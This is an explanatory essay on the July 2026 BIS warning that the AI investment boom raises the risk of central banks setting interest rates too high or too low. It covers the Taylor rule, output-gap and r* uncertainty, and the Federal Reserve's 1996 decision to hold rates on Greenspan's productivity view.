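# The BIS warning on AI and interest-rate errors (July 2026) and the Federal Reserve's productivity bet of the 1990s

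## How central banks set interest rates without seeing the economy's capacity

In July 2026 four economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution that serves and advises the central banks that own it, warned that the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) makes it easier for central banks to set interest rates too low or too high. Their paper, *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), draws no parallel with the 1990s. Others have, usually citing 1996, when the US Federal Reserve held its interest rate despite falling unemployment because its chairman, Alan Greenspan, believed that computers had raised productivity. In both periods central bankers had to judge how much an economy could produce before prices began to rise faster, which no statistic measures.

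### From the policy rate to prices

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, which banks pay one another for overnight loans, and the Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the target for it. Other interest rates tend to follow it. When it falls, borrowing becomes cheaper, so households buy more and firms spend more on property and equipment. Firms then hire people to meet the extra demand, and wages and other costs may rise, pushing up prices. A higher policy rate has the opposite effects. The Federal Reserve cautions that none of these links is direct or immediate, so the FOMC has to judge where the economy is going as well as where it is.

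Spending depends on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. A loan at 5% costs the borrower only 2% in purchasing power if prices are rising by 3% a year. So when inflation rises, a central bank has to raise its rate by more than inflation has risen. The Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy* lists this rule among three principles of good policy. If the central bank raises its rate by less, the real rate falls and borrowing gets cheaper when demand is already too strong. Real rates also affect spending through household wealth, as the San Francisco Fed's *How does monetary policy affect the U.S. economy?* explains. Economists call the extra spending that follows a rise in share or house prices the wealth effect.

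### What central banks have to estimate

Potential output is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. Output can exceed this level for a while because factories can add shifts and staff can work overtime. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential. When the gap is positive, demand is straining capacity and inflation tends to rise. A negative gap means some workers and machines are idle.

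Nobody can observe potential output. *The Output Gap*, an International Monetary Fund explainer by Jahan and Mahmud, describes two common ways to estimate it. One fits a smooth trend to past output and treats that trend as potential. The other adds up what the available labour and capital ought to produce. Trends are hardest to estimate near the end of the data, so estimates of potential output are least certain for the recent past, which policymakers care about most.

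The natural rate of unemployment, also called the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment), is the rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. It corresponds to potential output. By a rule of thumb known as Okun's law, the unemployment rate is about half a percentage point lower for each extra 1% of output relative to potential. Estimates of the natural rate change a great deal over time. The midpoint of the range of FOMC policymakers' longer-run estimates fell from 5.65% in May 2010 to 4.15% in June 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate*.

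The natural rate of interest, also called the neutral rate or r* ("r-star"), is the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Spending slows when the real policy rate is above r* and speeds up when it is below. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, compared r* to "a mythical beast" in a speech on AI and monetary policy (Paulson, 2026). Researchers infer it from surveys of forecasters, models of output and inflation, or the prices of inflation-protected bonds. Many US estimates have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020, according to "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). The estimates differ widely from model to model, and each is very uncertain.

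Statisticians do measure labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) puts its growth in US business outside farming at about 2.5% a year from 2023 to mid-2026, against 1.1% from 2011 to 2019. But the figures fluctuate from quarter to quarter and agencies revise them, which makes it hard for a central bank to identify the underlying trend it needs to know. Potential output is roughly the hours people can work multiplied by what they produce per hour, so a bank that underestimates productivity growth by one percentage point a year will underestimate potential output by about 1% after one year and 2% after two.

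*Productivity and Employment*, from the economics commentary site Money and Banking, compares estimates of the US output gap available when policymakers had to decide with present estimates for the same quarters. Over 111 quarters since 1993, the average revision, up or down, was 1.2 percentage points. In 21 of those quarters the first estimate had the wrong sign, showing the economy below capacity when it was above, or the reverse. The errors also persisted, with every first estimate from 2002 to 2014 too pessimistic, by 1.5 points on average. Present estimates may also be revised.

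### The Taylor rule, and a mistake worth one percentage point

A simple formula shows what such errors do to interest rates. The Stanford economist John Taylor proposed it in 1993, and in the notation used here it reads:

**rate = r\* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap**

The 2 in brackets is the inflation target, in per cent. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, also set r* at 2, which gives a policy rate of 4% when inflation is on target and there is no output gap. Because inflation appears twice in the formula, each extra point of it adds 1.5 points to the rate, which satisfies the more-than-one-for-one principle. The formula closely tracked actual Federal Reserve policy from 1987 to 1992, except in 1987, when the Fed cut rates after the stock-market crash.

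Taylor did not want central banks to follow the formula mechanically. One reason, directly relevant to AI, was that interpreting potential output "involves predictions about productivity", which he doubted anyone could reduce to precise algebra. Some economists prefer rules that leave out the unobservable terms.

If an economy has an r* of 1%, inflation of 3% and output 1% above potential, the rule gives an interest rate of 1 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 5%. If the central bank wrongly believes that a new technology has made capacity 2% larger, it estimates the output gap at −1% instead of +1% and sets the rate at 4%.

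| Situation | r* | Inflation | Output gap | Rate from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity has not grown | 1 | 3 | +1 | 5% |
| Capacity has not grown, but the bank believes it is 2% larger | 1 | 3 | −1 (believed) | 4% |
| Capacity really is 2% larger | 1 | 3 | −1 | 4% |
| Capacity really is 2% larger, and r* has risen to 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 5% |

The mistaken bank sets its rate one point too low. With inflation at 3%, a policy rate of 4% is a real rate of 1%, which equals r*, so the bank is not restraining an economy that is overheating with inflation above target. If the extra capacity had existed, 4% would have been right, and a bank that didn't believe in that capacity and stayed at 5% would have kept people out of work unnecessarily. Both banks would see the same inflation and output.

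People tend to forget the last row. There, the technology is real and the bank has judged capacity correctly, but the right rate is still 5% because r* has also risen.

### Why faster productivity growth pulls rates both ways

When workers produce more per hour, each unit costs less to make and potential output rises. Wages and production can then grow faster without adding to inflation, which is a reason to set a lower policy rate than the same growth would otherwise require.

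The effect on r* comes through saving and investment. People who expect higher incomes save less now, while firms that expect new machines and software to earn more want to borrow and invest more. With less saving available and more demand for it, r*, the real interest rate that keeps the economy in balance, has to rise. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, described both effects in his speech *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics* (2026) and expected r* to rise "at least temporarily". His colleague Michael Barr said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that he had already raised his own estimate of r* modestly because of higher productivity. He thought the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for cutting rates.

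Which effect is stronger depends heavily on what people expect. In a Chicago Fed simulation, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster for ten years. The simulation uses a small model economy whose central bank follows a Taylor rule with an r* that moves. In one run, the surge surprises households and firms in every period. They never expect it to continue, so they do not spend in advance and r* does not change. Costs and inflation fall, and the rule gives a policy rate about 0.75 points lower for as long as the surge lasts. In the other run, households and firms foresee the whole surge. Inflation falls about as much, but households try to spend their future income early, r* rises, and the policy rate goes up by about 0.5 points, which puts it about 1.25 points above the rate in the first run.

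In this model, unlike in the worked example, the argument for a rate cut comes entirely from falling inflation. Output runs above potential in both simulations, because wages are slow to catch up with productivity and firms expand while labour is cheap.

Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, objected that wealth effects are small in practice. Many households cannot borrow against future income, and those that can may prefer to change their spending slowly. The Chicago economists added both features to their model, with about a third of households living hand to mouth, and the results still pointed in the same direction. The exact sizes of the effects deserve less trust because the model has no capital investment.

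Bond markets offer less support for the idea that AI will raise r*. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the movements in four bond-based estimates of r* during three-day windows around major AI model releases in the first half of the 2020s. The estimates fell by 23 to 35 hundredths of a percentage point in total, though they should have risen if investors had expected AI to raise r*. The two economists acknowledge that the sample is short and the measures imprecise. AI could also lower r*, for instance by shifting income away from workers and widening inequality. But anyone who raises their estimate of r* because of AI is relying on theory, and the market evidence so far points the other way.

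### When the spending comes first

A data centre adds to demand from the day construction starts, because it needs builders, chips and power equipment, but it produces nothing until it opens. Even then, the firms that rent its computing power have to retrain staff and reorganise their work before they get more done. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it climbs, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Share prices rise before the productivity gains arrive, because investors expect them, and shareholders spend some of their increased wealth.

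Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, likens the promise of AI to a "news shock", an announcement about future supply that raises demand today. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026) lists data centres, electricity, memory chips and share prices among the places where the higher demand shows. The US figures fit that description. According to Money and Banking, AI-related investment was contributing about one percentage point to annual economic growth by early 2026, just short of its 1999 peak. Productivity had already picked up before the investment boom began, so the boom cannot have been the cause.

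Early in such a boom, actual output rises while potential output does not, so the output gap in the Taylor rule widens. If people also expect to be richer, r* rises too. Both changes point to a higher rate. The reason to lower it comes later, when capacity grows. The Chicago Fed paper also simulates its fully expected surge with a central bank that leaves r* unchanged in its rule and reacts only to inflation and the output gap as they appear. Inflation then goes above target instead of below it, and the bank eventually raises rates further than if it had moved at the start.

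Musalem concludes that a central bank should restrain demand now and cut rates later if the productivity gains appear. But if productivity has already risen and the statistics have missed it, which the J-curve makes quite possible, following this advice would hold back an economy that has room to grow.

### A higher level or faster growth

Productivity can rise once to a lasting higher level, or its growth rate can rise permanently, and for some years the two may look alike. Suppose productivity has been growing by 1.5% a year and a new tool makes every worker 5% more productive, but firms take five years to adopt it. Measured growth will be about 2.5% a year for those five years and then fall back to 1.5%. A permanent rise in growth to 2.5% would produce practically the same data for the first five years, but after ten years productivity would be about 5% higher than in the first case.

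The difference affects r* from the beginning, because r* depends on the growth that people expect from here on. In the textbook model that Musalem cites, a temporary productivity gain lowers r* because people know it will fade and save for what follows. A gain that has fully arrived and will last leaves r* roughly where it was, because expected growth has not changed, so no rise in the neutral rate offsets the extra capacity. Faster growth raises r* for as long as people expect it to continue.

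If productivity growth falls back to the 1 to 1.5% of the 2010s, Paulson would expect a long-run policy rate of around 2.5%. If AI produces a surge lasting roughly three to five years, followed by growth of about 2.25%, she would expect about 3.1%. If growth rises above historical trends and stays there, she would expect perhaps 3.5%. Her figures include inflation, so with inflation at 2% they correspond to an r* of about 0.5%, 1.1% and 1.5%. She thinks it will take years to tell which of these is happening. Money and Banking observes that the standard statistical methods for estimating potential output eventually catch up with a one-off gain in capacity, but they can lag behind a change in trend growth for years, and their estimates of the output gap will be wrong in the same direction all that time.

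## What the BIS economists warned of in July 2026

The warning came in BIS Bulletin 130, a six-page paper by Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta, Enisse Kharroubi and Matthias Rottner. It was published on 28 July 2026, in the week of a Federal Reserve rate decision. It is a staff paper and carries a notice that its views are not necessarily those of the BIS or its member central banks. Aldasoro and colleagues do, however, thank Pablo Hernández de Cos, the general manager of the BIS, for his comments. Six weeks after it was published, he drew on the paper in a speech in Mumbai, *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (Hernández de Cos, 2026).

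The BIS had already published a chapter, *Artificial intelligence and the economy*, in June 2024 on what AI could do to productivity, consumption, investment and labour markets. By July 2026 the four economists judged the boom large enough to shape the global outlook as it unfolded. They described its effects on demand as already large and visible, and its effects on supply as possibly bigger but uncertain in size and timing.

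### Spending, share prices and debt

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that spending on data centres, the equipment inside them and factories for IT hardware has risen to 0.8% of GDP in the United States. Their Australian figure has risen to more than 1%, but it covers all capital spending on buildings and equipment in information, media and telecommunications, according to the *Online annex* to the Bulletin. That would include phone masts and television studios, so the figure probably overstates what Australia spends on AI.

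The American figure is narrower, but it exaggerates the pressure on American capacity because much of the equipment comes from abroad. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual economic report, records a sharp rise in US imports of AI-related products, about 60% of them from Asia. A server assembled in Asia adds to US investment without using American factory capacity, although builders and electricity have to be supplied locally.

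Aldasoro and colleagues also cite a forecast that global AI investment will grow from $500 billion today to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030. The forecast is based on projections from Goldman Sachs and the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

Export prices offer more direct evidence that demand has grown faster than supply. Over two years, US export prices for goods with a high AI content rose markedly, while the prices of other exported goods fell or stayed roughly flat. AI firms had increased their investment much faster than their chip suppliers had. These are the prices businesses pay for chips and servers, and they affect consumer prices only indirectly, if at all.

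The boom also reaches households through the stock market. AI firms made up 24% of the total value of US listed companies in 2022 and 40% in 2025. The researchers used a list of 298 AI firms worldwide and counted each company's whole market value, including the part from other lines of business. They say the higher share prices have supported consumption through wealth effects, notably in the United States, but they do not estimate the extra spending.

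AI firms' investment has outgrown the cash their businesses generate, so they are borrowing to fund more of it. They raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, and their share of all bond issues by non-financial companies rose from about 4% to 8%. They also owed $200 billion in private credit (loans from investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system), compared with almost nothing in 2016. That figure comes from the commercial database PitchBook and includes companies filed under "Big Data" and "Cloud Tech", some of which may have little to do with AI. Borrowing on this scale makes the extra demand less dependable. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that if share prices fell and lenders became more cautious, investment could shrink, reducing demand.

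### The evidence for higher productivity

The Bulletin's main measure on the supply side is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that hours worked and the amount of capital do not explain. A firm that buys each employee a second computer may raise its output per hour, but its TFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra equipment accounts for.

In the studies that Hernández de Cos cites, generative AI raised productivity by 10% to 65% in work such as coding, consulting and professional writing, and less experienced workers usually gained the most. How much the whole economy gains depends on whether firms reorganise and whether workers and capital move to where they have become more useful.

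Aldasoro and colleagues estimated the economy-wide effect by taking the median of six studies, which is 0.48 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. Four of the studies cover the United States, one the euro area and one the G7 countries. Two come from the same research group at the OECD. All six project what AI could do, so their median does not measure its effect so far. Four date from 2023 or 2024, when AI systems were far less capable than they are now, so their estimates may be too low.

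If potential output grew half a percentage point a year faster and a central bank missed this completely, it would underestimate potential output by about 2% after four years. The Taylor rule would then give an interest rate one percentage point too high.

Aldasoro and colleagues compared countries to find out whether productivity is already rising. They used an AI preparedness index that International Monetary Fund researchers compiled for 174 countries in 2023. It gives equal weight to four things: a country's digital networks, the skills of its workers and its labour-market policies, its capacity for innovation and openness to trade, and its legal and ethical rules. Across 19 countries, those with higher scores had faster labour productivity growth from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. The four economists say that some of AI's effects "may already be materialising", and Hernández de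 Cos called the evidence preliminary but encouraging.

The evidence is weak, mainly because the index measures good schools, fast networks, open markets and competent regulators rather than AI use, and all of these could raise productivity without AI. The scores predate the growth, so the growth cannot have caused them, but many other explanations remain. With only 19 countries and two years of data, one or two unusual cases could also change the slope of the line.

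Several of the Bulletin's other findings are based on the same index. In a sample of 14 countries, business investment has grown faster in those with high scores than in those with low scores. In a sample of 24, higher scores were associated with a fall in consumption as a share of GDP. Aldasoro and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a sign of investment-led growth, but it does not support the idea that AI wealth has set off a consumer boom in the countries best placed to benefit.

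### Early signs in the labour market

Aldasoro and colleagues say AI has displaced few workers so far, although they see early signs of displacement in work such as call centres. Many firms are experimenting and waiting. In recent earnings calls, nearly 80% of firms indicated plans to automate more of their production and replace labour with machines. The researchers used a large language model to analyse the calls, counting any "actual or potential" reduction in labour due to AI or automation. The 80% could therefore include companies that only mentioned they might replace staff with conventional machinery.

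US employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in industries with high exposure to AI than in those with low exposure. The comparison starts in the third quarter of 2023 according to the Bulletin's text but in the third quarter of 2024 according to its graph, so it is unclear whether the gap developed over two years or one. The measure of exposure is also crude. It is the share of data scientists in an industry's workforce, which indicates where people work with data but reveals little about whose jobs AI could do. In a similar regression in BIS's annual report, productivity rose faster in the exposed industries. That fits the idea that AI let them produce more with fewer people, but industries with many data scientists also differ from the rest in other ways.

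Unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in countries with high AI preparedness scores and stayed flat in those with low scores. (Aldasoro and colleagues call the figure an average, though their graph plots medians.) Even if AI caused the rise, the implication for interest rates would be unclear. If the natural rate of unemployment has not changed, Okun's law implies that output is about 1.5% lower relative to potential, and the Taylor rule implies a policy rate 0.75 points lower. But if the natural rate has also risen by 0.75 points, because the people losing their jobs lack the skills for the new ones, there is no additional slack and no reason to cut.

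Aldasoro and colleagues take the second possibility seriously, suggesting that AI may create jobs that unemployed people cannot fill. As evidence, they cite a graph in which the relationship between vacancies and unemployment is steeper for the seven countries with high preparedness scores than for the seven with low scores. But in the annex they use the same graph to link low scores to weaker matching of workers to jobs. The two readings conflict, so the graph does not even show whether AI is raising or lowering the natural rate of unemployment.

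### Why an expected boom can raise inflation

Aldasoro and colleagues note that standard macroeconomic models tend to predict that AI will be inflationary, because households that expect higher incomes start spending them before the extra capacity exists. Even if households do not foresee the boom, rising share prices can lift their spending. Three weeks earlier, Philip Lane, the chief economist of the European Central Bank, had treated a permanent rise in productivity and incomes as the natural benchmark in a dinner speech, *AI and monetary policy* (Lane, 2026).

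The effect on inflation weakens, and may reverse, in two cases. In the first, productivity grows faster than people expected, so supply expands before they have adjusted their spending. Gambacorta, one of the four, had already noted in slides for a keynote speech that a productivity gain could lower inflation at first if people did not fully anticipate it. In the second, households worry about losing their jobs to AI, so they save more as a precaution. This fear may also make employees less willing to press for higher pay.

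Inflation therefore depends on the difference between the productivity people expect and the productivity they get. A central bank has to estimate both, and its own actions also affect the outcome, which Aldasoro and colleagues do not discuss when they describe the standard models. In the Chicago Fed's simulations, a fully expected productivity surge raised inflation only when the central bank ignored the rise in r*, so the claim that AI is inflationary partly assumes that central banks respond too slowly.

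Any effect of AI on inflation in 2026 is hard to separate from the much larger effect of the conflict in Iran. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs analysis in suggesting that AI may already be adding modestly to inflation. But the conflict, which began in late February, closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut oil supplies, and the BIS puts the rise in global inflation since then at half a percentage point. AI data centres were also raising demand for electricity while energy was becoming scarcer.

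### The argument for errors in both directions

The Bulletin's warning takes up only two paragraphs. Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI affects demand and supply at the same time, and some of the changes are temporary while others will last.
2. Most of the demand comes early. The productivity gains, if they come, build up gradually.
3. The effects differ from one industry to another, which makes the underlying trend harder to see.
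4. Central banks judge the economy against benchmarks that nobody can observe, such as the natural rates of interest and unemployment, and AI may be changing those benchmarks.
5. A central bank that misjudges the benchmarks is more likely to set the wrong interest rate.

Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that the risk of "policy miscalibration" has increased. If central banks overestimate the improvement in supply or underestimate the rise in demand, they may keep rates too low. If they make the opposite mistake, they may keep rates too high and restrain the economy unnecessarily. The four economists do not say which error is more likely, though their evidence for the rise in demand is clearer than their evidence for the improvement in supply, which might suggest that rates are more likely to be too low in the early years.

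The first four premises are hard to dispute. The fifth is less secure, because errors with a common cause can cancel. In the previous section's worked example, AI had made capacity 2% larger and raised r* from 1% to 2%, and the right policy rate was 5%. A central bank that noticed neither change would also have set 5%, because its mistaken belief that the economy was overheating would have offset its underestimate of the neutral rate. The cancellation is exact only because of the numbers chosen, but it shows that greater uncertainty about the benchmarks need not produce an equally large increase in mistakes about the rate. The bank most at risk is one that recognises only one of the two changes, for instance by counting the new capacity but not the rise in r*.

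Aldasoro and colleagues also do not estimate how much AI adds to the errors central banks already make. AI might make the usual error in output-gap estimates slightly worse or double it, and the Bulletin contains no model or calculation that would help to determine which is more likely.

Some press accounts reported only half of the warning. 金融界's *“央行的央行”警告：AI正成为利率决策的干扰项* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, warned that central banks might set rates too low and cause inflation that would be hard to contain. It called this the greatest hidden danger in global monetary policy and did not mention that rates might also be set too high. The Bulletin does not rank the dangers, and it gives both errors in the same sentence. Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* reported both errors and named the four economists, but it described setting rates too high in stronger terms than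 the Bulletin did, as accidentally causing a recession. Jones's Reuters article, *BIS says AI boom risks clouding central banks' inflation signals*, also covered both ways of misreading the economy, but it attributed the staff paper to the BIS itself and reported that the paper stopped short of policy recommendations.

The paper gives its advice in one sentence: "a gradual and data-dependent approach may help reduce the risk of policy errors." Gradual means moving rates in small steps, and data-dependent means basing each step on new figures. Aldasoro and colleagues do not say how small the steps should be, which figures should count most, or what reading would justify a change of course. The advice is also in tension with their own argument that AI makes the data harder to interpret. Economists disagree about whether small steps are the right response to this kind of uncertainty.

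### Four long-run scenarios for the natural rate of interest

The Bulletin covers the next few years. For the longer run, the BIS's 2026 annual report simulates four scenarios with a model in which AI can take over a growing share of the economy's tasks. The model has two kinds of household, workers and owners of capital, who spend different shares of their income. Firms pay for further innovation and automation only if they expect it to be profitable.

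| Scenario | Growth of output | Workers' share of income | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at about 2% a year | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all | Stays at its level before AI |
| Bounded productivity boost | Rises permanently by a fixed amount | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating as AI improves itself | Falls towards zero | Rises |
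| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below its old trend | Falls substantially, though less than with transformative AI | Rises, then falls below its level before AI |

In the two scenarios with lasting gains, r* rises because investment becomes more profitable. According to the BIS, nothing like even the bounded boost has happened since the Industrial Revolution. None of the four scenarios is a one-off rise in the level of productivity.

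The demand bottleneck arises because automation moves income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn, and towards further investment in AI. Workers who lose their jobs also buy less. Firms eventually see that too few people will be able to buy what more automation would produce, so they stop investing in it. Productivity stalls even though the technology could still advance, and r* falls because there is less demand for investment.

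This scenario is awkward for a central bank because growth and r* rise at first, much as they do in the bounded boost. A bank that raised its estimate of r* would be right for some years and then increasingly wrong. Medium-term inflation moves in the same direction as r* and would go from too high to too low. Which path the economy takes depends on how far AI profits rely on consumer spending, how quickly competition cuts those profits, and how soon AI products become obsolete. The BIS considers all three currently uncertain and assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. It calls for monetary policy strategies that are "robust across a wide range of scenarios" but doesn't name one.

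Hernández de Cos took up the last three scenarios in his Mumbai speech on 10 September and left out business as usual. He said that the objectives of monetary policy had not changed but that AI was making the economy harder to read, and that the gap between actual and estimated output gaps might grow. This is the Bulletin's argument about measurement, now backed by the general manager. He spoke of a greater need for measurement, judgement and "policy agility", but did not repeat the warning that rates could end up too low or too high, or the advice to move gradually. Agility suggests a readiness to change course quickly, which is hard to reconcile with small steps unless the central bank also knows when to abandon them.

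He and the annual report also say the investment boom could collapse. The largest technology companies are racing to build, and each may invest too much for fear of losing the market. In a second BIS model, the sector's total return, net of investment and debt costs, shrinks as the race continues and could turn negative if AI disappoints. A collapse could leave a central bank facing a sudden loss of demand soon after it had raised rates to restrain the boom. The speech and the report both compare the danger with earlier investment manias, including the canals of the 1830s and the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. Their comparison with the 1990s is about the money investors lost on a real technology, not about how the Federal Reserve judged productivity in 1996.

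## The Federal Reserve's decision to hold rates in 1996

The FOMC left the federal funds rate at 5.25% at three meetings between July and September 1996, while unemployment fell below Federal Reserve economists' estimated range for the natural rate. Greenspan thought the economy was more productive than the official statistics showed, but he had little direct evidence, and the statistics came closer to his view only later.

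### Low unemployment and falling core inflation

The Fed had doubled its rate from 3% to 6% in the year from February 1994 to head off inflation. It then cut the rate three times, to 5.25%, because forecasters expected growth to slow sharply. Kevin Kliesen and David Wheelock give this background in the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), which appeared two weeks before the BIS Bulletin.

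Growth turned out stronger than expected. At the July 1996 meeting, Michael Prell, who ran the staff forecast, reported that output had grown at an annual rate of about 3% in the first half of the year, while potential output was growing at 2%. Unemployment was 5.6% in May, and the staff estimated the natural rate at 5.5% to 6%. If growth continued at that pace, the staff expected unemployment to fall below that range and inflation to rise.

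Core inflation had so far fallen. In his *Testimony* to Congress on 18 July, Greenspan (1996) put it at an annual rate of 2.8% for the first half of the year, about half a percentage point lower than a year earlier, though energy prices had pushed the overall rate up to 3.5%. The FOMC had no numerical inflation target then, but its members wanted inflation to come down further.

The Taylor rule shows roughly how much the appropriate policy rate depended on the natural rate of unemployment. By August unemployment was 5.1%, or 0.65 points below the middle of the staff's range for the natural rate. Under Okun's law, that gap implies output about 1.3% above potential, and the Taylor rule would then add 0.65 points to the policy rate. If the natural rate had fallen to 5.1%, the rule would add nothing. The disagreement about capacity therefore amounted to two or three quarter-point rises.

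The Taylor rule cannot show whether 5.25% was the right rate. With core inflation at 2.8% and Taylor's r* of 2%, it gives 5.85% on the staff's view of unemployment and 5.2% on the more optimistic one. With a price index that showed inflation half a point lower, both results would fall by 0.75 points, to below the rate the FOMC set.

### Eleven votes to one

The FOMC's twelve voting members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents. The other seven presidents take part in the discussion but don't vote. At each of the three meetings, eleven members voted to hold the rate, and Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against because he wanted a modest rise. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996) give his reasons.

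| Meeting | Latest unemployment rate | Stern's argument for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 July | 5.6% (May) | Strains on capacity could speed up inflation, and conditions were good for reducing it further |
| 20 August | 5.4% (July) | Without a large and lasting improvement in productivity, strong demand could push inflation up |
| 24 September | 5.1% (August) | Long periods of tight labour markets had eventually brought rising inflation |

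The majority saw higher inflation as the greater risk. In July it changed the standing instruction for policy between meetings from neutral to a bias towards raising rates, and it kept that bias in August and September. By September the members had agreed that any news suggesting higher inflation should lead to a prompt increase.

Most of the reasons Fed officials had for waiting were unrelated to computers. The economy seemed to be slowing after growing very fast in the spring, and core inflation was steady or falling. In July the majority noted that the real policy rate was only slightly below its early 1995 peak, so policy was not loose. They expected any rise in inflation to be gradual and thought a small rate increase could reverse it. They also worried that financial markets would overreact to the first increase after a series of cuts, because investors would expect more.

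Productivity was a minor topic in the August discussion. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, members thought that better productivity would probably offset part of any increase in pay, but how much was "an open question". The September minutes explain at some length why the official productivity figures were probably too low, but members still drew a cautious conclusion. Some expected inflation to rise and were unsure only when and by how much, while many others doubted that it had to rise.

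The minutes support a weaker claim than the popular account in Fortune (2026), which says Greenspan's colleagues agreed to hold rates because he persuaded them that the government's numbers were wrong. Some members probably thought the productivity story was wishful thinking but still voted to wait a few weeks for more data.

Sources differ on how many policymakers wanted a rise. Kliesen and Wheelock, relying on a book by the former chairman Ben Bernanke, write that a "substantial minority" of FOMC members favoured tighter policy by the second half of 1996. The Federal Reserve's September minutes mention only "a few members" who could have voted for a slight increase. These members thought the decision was close but saw no urgency, and they joined the majority. The minutes do not name them. The "substantial minority" may include Reserve Bank presidents who had no vote, which would explain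 part of the difference.

Laurence Meyer had been a governor for twelve days when the July meeting began. In *Inside the FOMC*, an extract from his memoir, he recalls being surprised at how passionately Greenspan supported the idea of a "New Economy" that could grow faster without inflation. Meyer was not convinced. He and Janet Yellen, then a governor and later the Fed's chair, both voted to hold at all three meetings, although Yellen is often counted among those who wanted a rise. Thirty years later, in *Remembering Greenspan*, Yellen (2026) said that Greenspan's command of economic data, and his willingness to dig through it himself, set him apart.

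Eleven days before the September meeting, the press article *How the Fed helped the US* (Tran, 1996) described Greenspan as fighting off colleagues who wanted higher rates, and it raised the possibility of a split. August's unemployment rate was the lowest in seven years.

Those who wanted to raise rates immediately argued that waiting might force the FOMC to raise them more later, which could disrupt the economy, and that the public might lose confidence that the Fed would control inflation. Greenspan's position did not contradict this argument, and Stern's August dissent accepted that a big enough improvement in productivity would remove the danger. The two men disagreed about what the Fed should do before anyone could show that the improvement had happened.

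### Greenspan's inference from profits

Greenspan had been thinking about computers and productivity for years. Anderson and Kliesen (2011), in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*, traced his argument through the transcripts of FOMC meetings. In December 1992 he told his colleagues that businesses had gained little from their computers because they lacked the software to use them, and that this might now be changing. His evidence included Microsoft's share price and a conversation with an old friend whose company used to supply motors for steel mills. Greenspan said the friend now thought about complete computer-run manufacturing systems instead of motors.

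In December 1995 Greenspan returned to the subject with a comparison from the economic historian Paul David, who had argued that major inventions such as electric power raised productivity only after a long delay. Greenspan called the productivity data "lousy" and said it would probably take five to ten years to find out whether his hypothesis was correct.

The staff had good reasons for doubt. Output per hour usually jumps early in a recovery, as firms produce more with the workers they already have. In August 1992 David Stockton, one of the Fed's senior economists, had reminded the FOMC that after the recession of the early 1980s many people mistook such a jump for a lasting improvement, put trend productivity growth at 2% or more, and were disappointed. Greenspan was also early, since economists now date the acceleration in productivity to around 1995, about three years after he first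 suggested it at length.

Greenspan did not act on the idea in 1994, when the FOMC raised rates steeply under his chairmanship. By 1996 he had more reason to question the staff's view of inflation. In a separate study of the 1994–95 rises, Kliesen presents evidence that the staff had consistently forecast more inflation than occurred, though the errors were modest.

Greenspan also had an argument that did not depend on measuring output correctly. It starts from unit labour costs, which are what a business pays its workers per unit produced. These costs rise when pay grows faster than productivity.

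Suppose pay per hour grows by 4% a year and measured productivity by 1%. Unit labour costs then rise by about 3%. If prices rise by only 2%, profit margins should shrink. A company that sold its output for $100 and paid its workers $70 would sell the same output for $102 a year later and pay them $72.10. The share of its revenue left after wages would fall from 30% to 29.3%.

But margins had been widening. If the figures for pay and prices are right, that can happen only when productivity grows by more than 2%. If productivity grew by 3%, the company would pay its workers $70.70 and keep 30.7% of its revenue. Greenspan inferred that productivity was probably growing faster than the statistics showed.

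The September minutes also describe competition so intense that firms could not pass higher costs on to customers. Firms therefore looked for savings, and many reported large gains in productivity. Profit margins were nevertheless high.

Profit margins can widen because materials, imported parts or borrowing have become cheaper, as well as because productivity has risen. Anyone inferring higher productivity from wider margins therefore has to account for those costs first.

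The other weakness concerns the kind of mistake the statisticians had made. Overstating inflation cannot explain the widening margins. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing revenue by a price index, so if they overstate inflation, they understate productivity growth. In the example, revenue per hour grows by about 3%, made up of 2% from prices and 1% from productivity. If prices had really risen by only 1%, productivity and unit labour costs would each have risen by 2%. Revenue per hour would still have grown more slowly than pay, and margins would still have shrunk. The official figures can be reconciled with rising margins only if the statisticians missed some revenue or overstated pay.

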